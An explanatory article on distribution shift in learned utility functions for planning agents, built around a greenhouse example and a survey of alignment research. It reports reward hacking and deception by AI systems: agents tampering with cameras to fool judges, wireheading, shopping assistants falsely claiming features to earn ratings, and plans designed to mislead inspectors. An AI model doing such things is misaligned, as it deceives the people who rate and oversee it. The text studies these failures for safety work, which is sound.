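# Distribution shift in learned utility functions as AI systems plan further ahead

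## The parts of a planning agent with a learned utility function

Some AI systems choose their actions by planning. A learned world model predicts the results of several courses of action, a learned utility model scores those results, and the system takes the course with the highest score. The utility model stands in for the judgement of the people the system is supposed to serve. It was trained on a sample of situations for which somebody had already supplied the right scores. Distribution shift becomes a problem when planning leads the system into situations unlike that sample, because the scores there can be badly wrong and the system may give no outward sign of it.

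*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the predictive half of the design to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that living things carry "working models" of the world in their minds and can try out actions on these models before acting. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 turned the idea into a program that combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in one loop. In Dyna, the environment supplies a reward after each action. Outside games and simulations, the environment usually doesn't supply a reward, so a utility model has to provide it.

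### One decision, step by step

A hypothetical agent runs the heating in a tomato greenhouse. Each hour it can heat (which adds about 3 °C), hold the temperature, or open the vents (which removes about 2 °C). The grower has rated 2,000 moments from past seasons on a scale from 0 to 10, all at temperatures between 12 and 26 °C. Warmer was better across that range, so the utility model learned to add one point for every 4 °C.

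It is six in the morning and 20 °C inside. The agent plans two hours ahead and can heat, hold or vent in each hour, so it has nine possible sequences. The world model predicts the outcome of each. For example, heating twice gives 26 °C, heating once and then holding gives 23 °C, and venting twice gives 16 °C. The utility model scores those three end states at 6.5, 5.75 and 4. The planner, which searches for the actions whose predicted outcome scores highest, returns "heat, heat".

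The agent then carries out only the first hour of the plan. Afterwards the thermometer reads 22.4 °C instead of the predicted 23, perhaps because of the wind, and the agent repeats the whole process from 22.4. Control engineers call this model-predictive control. Replanning corrects small prediction errors before they accumulate. It doesn't correct errors in the scores, because no instrument in the greenhouse measures how pleased the grower is.

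In symbols, write *s* for the current state, *f* for the world model, *û* for the utility model and *a*₁, …, *a*_H for a sequence of actions. The planner looks for the sequence that maximizes

*û*( *f*(*s*, *a*₁, …, *a*_H) ).

*H* is the planning horizon, the number of steps ahead that the planner predicts and scores. (Some agents add up the scores of all the states along the way where this one scores only the last. The arithmetic changes but the design doesn't.)

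When *H* is 6, there are 729 sequences, and the highest-scoring one is six straight hours of heating, which ends at 38 °C with a score of 9.5. The grower has never rated a greenhouse at 38 °C and would give it a 2 on seeing one. When *H* was 2, every state in the six o'clock plan was within the range the grower had rated. But a short horizon doesn't guarantee this, because an agent that replans every hour can also reach 38 °C on two-hour plans, three degrees at a time.

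### Reward, value and the other terms

| Term | Meaning | In the greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
| True utility | The score that the people concerned would want the agent to use; the utility model approximates it | The grower's own 2 for 38 °C |
| Reward | A score for one state by itself | 5 for this hour at 20 °C |
| Value | An estimate of all the reward that will follow from a state | 20 °C with a full fuel tank has a higher value than 20 °C with an empty one |
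| Training states | The sampled states that came with correct scores or comparisons | The 2,000 rated moments |
| Planned states | The states that the planner's chosen actions lead to, in prediction or in fact | 38 °C under the six-hour plan |
| Imagined state | A state that the world model produced and nobody observed | The 23 °C predicted for seven o'clock |
| Distribution shift | A difference between how often states occur in training and how often they occur in use | 38 °C never occurs among the ratings and occurs daily under six-hour plans |
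| Overoptimization | Searching so hard for a high score that true utility falls while the score rises | Between 26 and 38 °C the score climbs from 6.5 to 9.5 and the grower's rating drops from 6.5 to 2 |

Reward and value are easy to confuse, and the difference matters a good deal once horizons come into it. Value is usually a discounted sum,

*V* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …,

where *r*₀, *r*₁ and so on are the rewards hour by hour and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a greenhouse that earns 5 every hour for ever has a value of 50. Chess shows why anyone needs the second notion. The only reward in chess comes at the end of the game, so a program that looks eight moves ahead usually reaches positions with no reward at all and has to estimate what they are worth. IBM's Deep Blue did this with hand-written rules about pieces and positions.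 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did it with a trained neural network, which is a learned value function in exactly the sense of the table.

An agent almost never has access to the true state of the world, so it maintains an estimate based on partial observations. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video models, distinguishes between the world as it evolves, the video that records part of it, and the representation that a model builds from the video. In general, the representation does not equal the world's state. A utility model that scores "the state" is therefore scoring a list of numbers inside the machine, and its scores can only be as good as the match between those numbers and the greenhouse.

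### Why the agent has to learn its utility function

Designers cannot simply write the utility function down, although the standard mathematical description of an agent's situation includes a reward function as if it were a given. The Shanghai team, like most of the field, lists states, actions, observations, the rules that connect them, a discount factor and a reward function *R*.

In 2023 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that nobody can write down *R* for a capable agent with a complicated goal in a complicated environment. Much earlier discussion of advanced AI had imagined an arbitrarily powerful planner with a fixed goal. Such an agent would need what Millidge calls a utility oracle, a function that is present from the start and assigns a consistent score to any state of the world.

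His test case is the paperclip maximizer, the stock example of a powerful AI with a simple and pointless goal. It wants as many paperclips as possible in the reachable universe. To program this goal, you have to decide what the utility function takes as its input.

If the utility function takes the agent's observations as input, the designers must know in advance what a universe full of paperclips looks like through the agent's sensors, which they probably don't. The agent also gets credit only for the paperclips in view. Turning away from a pile to make more would lower its score, so the best plan may be to keep looking at the pile. And if the agent gains or loses a camera, the function no longer fits its input.

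The function could instead take the agent's internal estimate of the world. Paperclips outside the agent's view would then count, and a new camera would disrupt the function less, as long as the agent learned to translate its readings. But the designers would have to know which internal numbers stand for paperclips in a machine that doesn't exist yet and may be far more capable than they are. If the agent keeps learning, its representation of the world may also change and no longer match the one the function was written for. The designers could define the goal in human concepts and learn a translation from those concepts to the internal numbers, but Millidge points out that this is much the same as learning the utility function, with an extra step.

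So the agent needs a learned function, fitted to examples of states together with their scores, and that is the utility model.

Millidge says he cannot prove the impossibility. His argument rests on difficulty, and it has exceptions such as chess and Go, where the rules are fixed and a few lines of code can check who won. It also does not rule out an agent with a wrong hard-coded function, which could still be dangerous. But the argument seems strong enough for someone building an agent, because the goals people care about are harder to specify than a count of paperclips.

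The researcher Steven Byrnes disputed Millidge's main example of an agent with a built-in utility function, which was AIXI. AIXI is a theoretical agent, devised by Marcus Hutter, that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and needs unlimited computing power to do so. Byrnes replied, while allowing that he might be confused, that AIXI has no utility function. It receives reward through an input channel and predicts future rewards in the same way as it predicts future sensor readings. This matches Hutter's definition. The correction removes Millidge's example but if anything strengthens his conclusion, since even AIXI has to infer from past rewards what untried situations would bring. Byrnes added that AIXI explores too little, and so can stay permanently wrong about the rewards of actions it never takes. Unlimited computing power evidently doesn't solve this problem, which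 the greenhouse agent also has at 38 °C.

A learned utility function has a clear advantage over a hard-coded one because people can correct it later by giving it better examples. Its weakness is that it has to generalize beyond the examples it was trained on. Millidge is fairly hopeful that it can, because he expects utility models to generalize about as well as the rest of the system.

### Three sources of error

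When the greenhouse ends up in a bad state, the fault may lie in the prediction, the search or the score.

A wrong prediction is the most familiar case. For example, a vent jams, the world model has no data on jammed vents, and the temperature rises to 31 °C instead of the predicted 26 °C. The Shanghai team notes that the events that matter most, such as safety-critical failures and rare faults, may never appear in a fixed training dataset. They also warn that a video generator can produce very realistic futures and still be unreliable for control if it loses track of hidden state or cause and effect.

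Search is imperfect because computing power is limited. Over 24 hours, the greenhouse agent has about 282 billion action sequences to choose from. A planner that samples a few thousand of them will probably miss the one with the highest score.

The agent's other parts can work perfectly even when the utility function gives a plan the wrong score. The world model correctly predicts 38 °C and the planner correctly finds that no other plan scores higher, but the heat harms the tomatoes.

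A little algebra keeps these apart. Write *U* for true utility, *ŝ* for the predicted end state and *s′* for the state that the greenhouse in fact reaches. The gap between the score promised and the utility delivered is

*û*(*ŝ*) − *U*(*s′*) = [*û*(*ŝ*) − *U*(*ŝ*)] + [*U*(*ŝ*) − *U*(*s′*)].

The first bracket is the scoring error at the predicted state, and the second is the drop in the grower's rating caused by the prediction error. Suppose the world model predicts that a plan will bring the greenhouse to 38 °C, and the utility model scores that state 9.5. The grower would rate 38 °C a 2, but the greenhouse actually reaches 39 °C, which the grower rates a 1. The total gap is 8.5 points, with 7.5 from the utility model and 1 from the world model. This sum does not include search error, which is the difference between the highest score any available plan would get and the score of the plan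 that the planner found.

The three errors do different kinds of harm. Bad prediction and weak search tend to make an agent clumsy without necessarily steering it towards a wrong goal. Prediction errors can still bias the choice of plan, because a planner favours sequences whose results the world model makes look too good. A wrong score gives the agent a wrong goal, which it can pursue competently. Weak search can hide a wrong score. A planner that tried only twenty of the 729 sequences would probably have missed six hours of heating.

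A utility model may do well on every test its makers gave it and still fail on planned states. Part of the reason is that the planner acts, in effect, as an adversary of the utility model, though how far this goes depends on the horizon, the search and the data. A team deciding what to improve also needs to know what happens if it improves the world model and leaves the utility model alone. In the greenhouse, perfect prediction would remove 1 point of the 8.5 and leave the other 7.5. A better world model can even make things worse, since a cruder one, useless beyond two hours, might have kept anyone from setting a six-hour horizon. Whether better world models usually make things worse is an empirical question that a made-up greenhouse can't settle.

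### Where such agents exist in late 2026

World models are now a large field, and a survey by Wu and colleagues sorts them partly by what they predict, such as video frames or a latent state (a compressed internal representation that doesn't need to be turned back into images). Among their examples, V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 use predictive representations and imagined trajectories for planning and control, Genie learned interactive environments from unlabelled video, and Cosmos extends video prediction to physical machines. The survey also distinguishes predict-then-act planning, in which the system runs through something like the greenhouse loop before each action, from policy training, in which an agent practises inside the generated world and later acts without any search. In policy training, the scoring happens during training, so any mistakes in the scores carry over into the agent's habits.

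Agents built on language models fit the scheme more loosely, since they usually have no separate world model. Their developers still commonly optimize them against a learned score. They train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then adjust the language model until its output scores well.

These agents now take on long tasks. The usual measure of how long comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, fits a curve to each AI agent's chance of success, and reports the task length at which that chance is 50%. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update puts that length at about a human working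 week for the best models, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times behind the new figure are estimates, and the models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement and couldn't be checked automatically.

Companies' internal figures vary with the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described agents that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's agents finished only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. The task-length scale is also uneven. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

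These numbers measure how long a job would take a person, not the agent's planning horizon. An agent can finish a job that would take a person a week while predicting only a step or two ahead. But long jobs do give an agent more chances to reach states that nobody has rated.

The experiments with robots come closest to the greenhouse design, but most of them use closeness to a goal as the utility, not a model of anyone's preferences. In V-JEPA 2's robot trials, the experimenters supply a picture of the finished scene, and the planner picks the actions whose predicted representation is nearest to that of the picture. Such trials are good evidence about how prediction errors grow and how a hard search affects results when the score is imperfect. They are much weaker evidence about human values, because the score measures only the match with the picture and stays the same if the arm scrapes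 the table on its way to the right final position.

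## Choosing what the utility model scores and who supplies the judgements

The designers of a utility model have to choose what it scores and whose judgements it learns from. It can score the sensor readings that the world model predicts, the agent's internal estimate of the world, or a whole trajectory of states and actions. Each option can fail in a different way when planning reaches situations unlike those in the training data. The judgements can also introduce errors, sometimes because the judges look further ahead than the training method assumes.

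### Observations, internal states and trajectories

Observations are the easiest input to start with because people can look at them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. A learned predictor takes in camera footage and a sequence of actions and outputs a prediction of the footage that would follow. People rate the predicted footage, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and a search looks for the actions whose footage has the highest predicted rating. The design is the same as in the greenhouse example, except that a camera replaces the thermometer.

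But footage leaves things out. Some action sequences are too complicated to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The judges would still see a diamond on its pedestal and give a high rating. A harder search makes this worse, because it looks for anything that improves the footage, whether or not it protects the diamond. Extra cameras help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, since a sophisticated enough plan might fool those too. The greenhouse has the same weakness on a small scale, because if the utility model scores the thermometer reading, blowing warm air at the thermometer scores as well as heating the tomatoes.

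Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin made an early proposal to score the agent's model of the world instead. He was responding to two researchers, Ring and Orseau, who had imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent set its own observations. They argued that several kinds of agent would use the box, including any agent that maximizes an observed reward. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, defined utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model *q* of its environment from its history *h* of actions and observations. It then computes

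*u*(*h*) = Σ_z *P*(*z* | *h*, *q*) · *u*_q(*h*, *z*),

where *z* is a possible history of the model's internal states. In words, utility is an average over everything that might be going on behind the sensors, weighted by how probable each possibility is.

One of Hibbard's examples has an environment with three on-off variables, of which the agent can see two. The agent receives a utility of 1 whenever its guess matches the hidden third. The variables follow a fixed cycle, with a 1% chance of slipping at each step. The agent can overwrite its own sensor readings, but it leaves them alone because it would otherwise miss the slips and guess less accurately, which would lower its expected utility. This protection weakens in a fully predictable environment, where an agent with an accurate model no longer needs its sensors. Hibbard says he has shown the protection with examples but has not proved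 it for a broad class of agents.

Hibbard's approach runs into the problem Millidge raised, because the designers write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard has them describe what they care about ("John Smith is healthy"), and the agent later looks for a matching structure in its model, though he acknowledges that it may not find one. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he repeated the proposal and noted that such a utility function has to depend on the entire history, because the model does.

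"The state" also needs a careful definition. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) splits it into an inner state and whatever delusion the agent has imposed on its own signals. An agent whose utility depends only on the inner state has no incentive to deceive itself, while one whose utility is the reward signal does best when the signal sticks at its maximum. A learned utility model that receives all the internal numbers could produce either kind of agent, depending on which numbers it uses.

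Training the utility model on a predictor's internal state does not correct labels that were based on appearances either. The vault's predictor must represent the tampering somewhere to predict the footage correctly, so a builder might train the utility model on that internal state, using ratings from people who watched the footage. Two different functions fit those ratings. One reports whether the diamond is there, and the other predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. They agree on every example that the judges got right, but the second function fits better on the examples that the judges got wrong. Christiano and colleagues could not say which function training would find, and they treat this as an open problem.

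As Millidge warned, updating the world model can also change what its internal numbers stand for. The utility model will still produce scores, with no sign that its inputs have changed meaning. An easy precaution is to keep the original recordings with their ratings, so that the builder can run the recordings through the new world model and refit the utility model without asking the grower for new ratings.

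Scoring a whole trajectory can distinguish plans that end in the same state. Two plans may both end at 22 °C although one includes an hour at 40 °C, and a model that scores only the last state gives them the same score. Some goals also don't show up in any single state. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, trained an agent to eat apples in a simulated arena. No single frame shows an apple being eaten, because the apple is visible in one frame and gone in the next.

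The drawback of scoring whole trajectories is that the ratings cover far fewer of the possibilities. The grower's 2,000 ratings, spread over 14 degrees, come to about 140 per degree. If the grower rated 2,000 whole days instead, they would cover about one in 141 million of the action sequences that the agent can choose from in a day. A trajectory model therefore has to generalize much further from its examples. Short clips are a reasonable compromise, and most experiments use them. But events continue after a clip ends, and the judge will usually have a view about what happens next.

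### Why judges reward the means as well as the ends

With frost in the forecast, the grower might rate a greenhouse 9 with a full fuel tank and 6 with half a tank, because the fuel will be needed for heating. But if the utility model treats these ratings as hourly rewards, the agent can score very well by never turning on the heating, since that keeps the tank full.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show how much damage this confusion can do. The agent can "move" or "stay". The goal state gives a large reward *M*, but the agent can only reach it through a middle state with a reward of −1, and afterwards it has to start again from a common state that is hard to leave. In the table, *M* is 100 and each attempt to leave the common state has a 1% chance of success.

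| State | Reward | Value, counted from the common state | Where "move" leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | To the middle state, 1% of the time |
| Middle | −1 | 97.1 | To the goal |
| Goal | 100 | 99.0 | Back to the common state |

The best policy is to always move. The agent then spends about 100 steps in the common state for each one it spends in the middle state and each one at the goal, so it earns 99 points every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. The middle state has nearly the same value as the goal because it is one step away.

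Now suppose the utility model wrongly gives the middle state a reward of 5. Under the model, going round the loop earns 105 points every 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying in the middle state earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and its true average is −1, the worst that any policy can achieve. A much smaller mistake would have the same effect, because staying scores higher than looping whenever the model gives the middle state a reward above 0.99, which is less than a hundredth of the goal's reward.

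This failure depends on how much weight the agent gives to the long run. If the agent starts in the middle state with the faulty 5 and discounts later rewards with γ = 0.9, it cares mainly about the next ten steps. Staying for ever is worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50, while moving every time is worth about 108, mostly because the 100 arrives at once, so the agent moves and collects the 100. With γ = 0.99, it cares about the next hundred steps. Staying is then worth 500 and moving about 200, so it stays.

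Replanning can make the problem appear sooner. An agent that adds the scores of just two steps prefers "stay, then move" (5 + 100) to "move, then wait" (100 + 0). It stays, replans, faces the same choice and stays again.

Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for agents that maximize long-run average reward. They say that a learned reward conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from scale and a constant, it equals

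(1 − β) · reward + β · value.

If β stays above some fixed minimum, however small, the agent ends up at −1 once *M* is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave. With the numbers in the table, a β of just over 2% is enough.

The usual method of learning from comparisons can produce this error even when nobody makes a mistake. A judge sees two clips that start in the same state and end in different ones, and picks the better clip. Suppose the judge sensibly counts the rewards in each clip and adds the value of its last state. The learning method assumes that the judge counted only the rewards. Since the clips share their first state, only their last states can explain the choice, so the method treats each last state's value as its reward. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the three-state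 example, an agent trained this way always ends up in the middle state if *M* is even slightly above 1. Longer clips yield a blend of reward and value, but even a 2% share of value is too much.

Some evidence comes from real training runs. In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Real therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A system that had learned to treat the one-minute success as a reward might repeat that exercise indefinitely, since a cured patient would stop coming.

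In all of these cases, the valuable end can't recur often, but the stepping stone to it can. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the paper describes its definition of conflation as probably too strict for learned rewards in practice. A builder therefore can't use the theorem to estimate how often this will happen.

It does suggest using judgements as value when they turn out to be estimates of value. An agent that looks one step ahead and picks the next state with the higher value correctly moves on to the goal, because the goal's value of 99.0 is higher than the middle state's 97.1. The agent goes wrong when it adds these values up over successive steps as if they were rewards.

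### Asking about futures before the agent reaches them

The grower never rated 38 °C because no greenhouse had ever reached it, but the world model can produce a picture of a greenhouse at that temperature for the grower to rate. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a method called ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"). It is still the clearest procedure for training a utility model on sampled futures, and later work on learning costs from imagined states resembles it.

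The system first learns a generative model of trajectories from data it collects without a user, in these experiments mostly by acting at random. The model captures which states trajectories tend to start in and which states follow from which actions. It can then generate new trajectories and assign a probability to a given one.

Next, the system composes trajectories to show to the user. It doesn't wait for interesting ones to turn up. For each query it searches for the trajectory τ that maximizes

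*J*(τ) + λ log *p*(τ).

*J* measures how useful the user's answer would be, and *p* is the probability of the trajectory under the generative model. The second term penalizes unrealistic trajectories. The search may produce trajectories that make no sense to the user if λ is zero, and it produces only ordinary ones if λ is very large. ReQueST uses four versions of *J*.

| What the search looks for | Purpose | A greenhouse equivalent |
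|---|---|---|
| The highest predicted reward | To catch states that the utility model overrates | Six hours of heating, ending at 38 °C |
| The lowest predicted reward | To collect bad states, which ordinary data rarely contains | Vents open all night in January |
| The most disagreement within the utility model | To get labels that are likely to change its scores | 27 °C, just outside the rated range |
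| The greatest distance from everything labelled so far | To cover the remaining possibilities | A dark, very humid greenhouse at 20 °C |

Reddy and colleagues measured disagreement with an ensemble of four copies of the utility model, trained on the same labels from different random starting points. They compared each copy's output with the average. The user marks every step of a trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe, and each label carries a fixed reward, which in the navigation task was 1, 0 or −10 respectively. The system then retrains the ensemble and composes new queries, repeating this until the user is satisfied with what the queries reveal. The agent is deployed only after that, and it plans with the same world model, replanning as it goes.

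ReQueST performed best in the navigation task, where an agent had to reach a goal region on a flat map and avoid a trap. The agent started in the lower left corner, far from the trap, during training and in the upper right, close to the trap, during the test. Two baseline methods collected user judgements only on states that an agent had visited in training, so they never learned about the trap. Their agents got caught in it 75% of the time and never completed the test. ReQueST's utility model recognized 100% of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered one.

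Its early queries also exposed a mistake much like the one in the greenhouse. From a few demonstrations, the utility model had learned to reward going up and to the right, even beyond the goal. The search for high predicted reward therefore went to the upper right corner, where the user marked the states as neutral.

These results have major limitations. The "users" were programs that applied the correct reward function without error. In the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues wrote the world model by hand, and the queries could place the agent anywhere on the map. They describe their comparison of λ settings in that task as a sanity check, designed so that unrealistic queries should do best. In a second task, a simple car-racing game, fully realistic queries worked best. When the navigation agent was tested in its training conditions, ReQueST did no better than the baselines or did worse.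 In the car-racing game it beat them even though training and test conditions were identical, mostly because the baselines' queries were too alike and rarely showed unsafe states. A builder who expects little shift may therefore gain nothing from unrealistic queries, unless the ordinary data contains too few bad states.

### Human labellers and simulated outcomes

Rahtz and colleagues repeated the experiment with real people. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the apple arena, and a world model learned to predict video from their recordings. Labelling took only ten more hours. A contractor watched predicted 50-frame clips and used a mouse to draw a curve rating how good each moment was from −1 to 1. The first 500 clips came from random actions. The system then generated 200 more with the highest or lowest predicted scores. The deployed agent sampled 128 random 100-step trajectories,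 carried out the first half of the best one and planned again.

In the version of the arena with a cliff edge, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. A conventional agent that learned by trial and error ate all three, but only after falling off the edge more than 900 times. Over the whole process, ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than conventional training, and those during its training were contractors' mistakes at the controls. Labelling more than about 250 clips brought no further improvement.

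The contractors' curves also had the problem of means and ends, because the contractors were told to draw higher values as the agent got closer to an apple. An agent that maximized this score would walk up to an apple and stand beside it forever, like the agent in the middle state. So Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus of 100 points whenever the score rose to at least 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, which is what happens when the agent eats an apple. The fix worked because the designers knew in advance what success would look like, which will be less common outside games.

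ReQueST assumes that people can recognize a state that is unsafe or close to unsafe. Rahtz and colleagues think this holds for most current tasks but may fail for future systems that tamper with things in ways nobody can detect. They also give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where everything looks fine just before the cup breaks.

One response is to show judges what happens next, so that they don't have to guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with shopping assistants built on language models. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant can see the specifications. If the customer rates the conversation as soon as it ends, the assistant can earn a high rating by falsely claiming that a television has 8K. When assistants were trained on such immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility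 fell below zero.

In the alternative, a world model simulates the customer's decision and its result before anyone gives a rating, so the judge rates the conversation knowing how the simulated television purchase turned out. During training, a larger language model played both the customer and the judge. Afterwards, 200 people tried the assistants.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
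|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally before they learned the outcome. A builder who had measured only immediate satisfaction would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one.

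Liang and colleagues argue that the method can tolerate an inaccurate world model because errors in the simulated outcome don't depend on what the assistant told the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting its answers. The argument is good for a shopping assistant but weaker for a planning agent, which chooses actions by searching the world model and will tend to find ones whose results the model overestimates. The outcomes were also very simple, since the television either met the requirement or didn't, and the customer found out at once. Liang and colleagues say that longer chains of cause and effect would need something more elaborate.

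### Futures that judges cannot assess

As the horizon grows, judges may be unable to evaluate even an honest and complete simulation. Stuart Armstrong's "siren worlds" thought experiment takes this worry to its extreme. In it, a malicious and extremely intelligent AI designs possible futures and must describe each one honestly to people, who approve or reject it. A future universe is vastly more complicated than any criteria people could use to inspect it, so the AI can design one that satisfies every criterion but hides terrible suffering where nobody would think to look.

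Armstrong then argues that no AI is needed to design such futures. If they are possible at all, a search through all possible futures will find them. He also describes "marketing worlds", which score as high as possible on whatever impresses the inspectors but don't deliberately hide anything. People in a marketing world might announce their happiness all day in case somebody is watching, which people in a truly happy world don't do. Automatic checks before the human inspection don't solve the problem, because the search then favours futures that both pass the checks and impress the inspectors.

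If marketing worlds fill the top of the ranking, a planner that takes the highest-scoring future is likely to choose one. This holds even if good futures greatly outnumber siren worlds, as they may if making people happy is easier than faking it. Armstrong's remedy is to search less. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million futures, and he thinks a set that small is unlikely to contain a siren world, provided that none of the options is itself a system built to impress the inspectors. He has no way to calculate the odds. A weak planner, such as the apple-arena agent that compares 128 random trajectories, is also unlikely to stumble on a future that exploits human psychology.

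Judges can also go wrong in simpler ways. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai points out that machine-learning systems have trouble with distribution shift and sees no reason to expect human values to be different. In the discussion that followed, Dai suggested that our values may make sense only in a small region of possible situations and be close to random outside it. If so, the grower is also a kind of utility model trained on a limited set of states, and the grower's rating of something utterly unfamiliar will mean very little.

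Another researcher replied that people can stop and reason, and that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the ones in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but doubted that this would hold up under strong optimization, since some arguments are extremely persuasive but wrong. Nobody has tested whether these checks work for judgements about remote futures, and it is hard to see how anyone could. But the shoppers misjudged a purchase with an immediate result after a short conversation with a fairly weak language model, so people are unlikely to do better when judging outcomes over the next century.

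Judges also can't look at a whole future, so some system has to decide what to include in the description they see. A description may score highly because the plan is good, or because the description is well written and leaves out the bad parts. One proposal in an online discussion of AI goals was to let judges decline to answer. Given "the AI makes a ton of paperclips", a judge would decline because the sentence leaves out whether the Earth survives.

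Letting judges refuse to score a description seems worthwhile. It deals with descriptions that are vague or too long to follow, and it pushes the system to express its plans in terms that people understand. The builder has to record refusals as refusals, because if those examples are dropped, the utility model will extrapolate scores for the very futures that the judges said they couldn't score. Refusal doesn't help when a judge wrongly believes that a description is complete, so judges would still rate a siren world.

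ARC's work suggests a way to avoid asking present-day judges the hardest questions. Christiano and colleagues mostly want AI systems to answer narrow questions honestly, such as whether anything has tampered with the sensors. In an appendix to their report, quoted in the forum discussion *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, they consider how such answers could guide a powerful AI. The obvious question, "How good are the consequences of action A?", is far too broad. To judge the distant future, people would also need facts that narrow answers can't explain to them.

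So the proposal leaves the judgement to other people, who would live in protected, fairly familiar conditions and have time to learn, argue and change their minds. Today's judges need to know whether those people are safe and whether anyone is manipulating them, not what they will conclude. Those questions are much closer to ones that judges can answer now. *How is ARC planning to use ELK* also includes a comment from ARC's side, whose writer would be happy with AI that gives people "time/space/safety to figure out what they want" and keeps their options open in the meantime.

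The proposal depends on honest answers to the narrow questions, and ARC presented getting them as an unsolved problem. An earlier version from 2012 defined utility by what hypothetical people would decide after reflecting for a very long time, and critics asked whether an AI could reason about such a definition at all. Others worried that people in an idealized setting might conclude they were living in a simulation, or might favour themselves over the people they were supposed to represent. Competition could also force decisions before anyone had finished reflecting.

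Still, under the proposal the utility model has to learn to recognize conditions in which people are safe, well informed and able to reverse a decision, instead of scoring every possible future. Judges can label examples of those conditions today.

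## Estimating how far planning leads from the training states

Judges can label only a sample of the states that an agent might reach. A builder needs to know how much of the agent's planning will happen outside that sample, and how wrong the learned utility function's scores could be there. Simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of both before deployment.

### Four causes of distribution shift

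Longer plans can reach more states. From 20 °C, two hours of actions can bring the greenhouse to between 16 and 26 °C, which is within the range the grower rated. Six hours can bring it to between 8 and 38 °C. Of the 729 six-hour sequences, 160 end outside the rated range, so an agent that picked its plans at random would end outside it about 22% of the time.

Search then selects unusual states from those within reach. The planner always picks the only six-hour sequence that ends at 38 °C. Extending plans from two hours to six raised the share that leave the rated range from 0% to 22%, and searching raised it from 22% to 100%.

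The agent's actions also change the world in which it later plans. After two months of very warm nights, the plants may be tall and weak, and the grower never rated plants like that at any temperature. Even a one-hour plan then starts outside the training states. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated a recommendation system whose suggestions alter the user's preferences. They found that optimizing the system's measure of success too far could make outcomes worse by the true measure. They argue that tests on fixed datasets are inadequate for such systems, because the data don't react to what the system does.

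Finally, the world changes by itself. For example, a new building may shade the greenhouse, or the grower may switch to a variety that likes cooler nights. Even superficial changes can greatly reduce a planner's success. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested planners on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a block to a target position. With a world model called LeWorldModel, the planner succeeded in 51% of trials in the usual scene, 22% when the block had a different colour and 6% when the background did, although the physical task was the same. Not every change had this effect. With a second world model, PLDM, the planner did just as well as before when the agent had a different shape.

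The four causes call for different remedies, so it is worth measuring them separately. The greenhouse's owner could make these comparisons:

| Cause | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Longer plans reach more states | Random two-hour plans with random six-hour plans |
| Search selects unusual states | Random six-hour plans with the highest-scoring ones |
| The agent changes the world | The agent's greenhouse with one that the grower still runs by hand |
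| The world changes by itself | The hand-run greenhouse now with the same greenhouse when the grower made the ratings |

### A bound on the average error

One simple bound applies whatever the cause, as long as true utility stays the same. Write *p*(*s*) for the share of training states that are in state *s*, *q*(*s*) for the share of planned states, and *e*(*s*) for the size of the utility model's error there. The average error on planned states is

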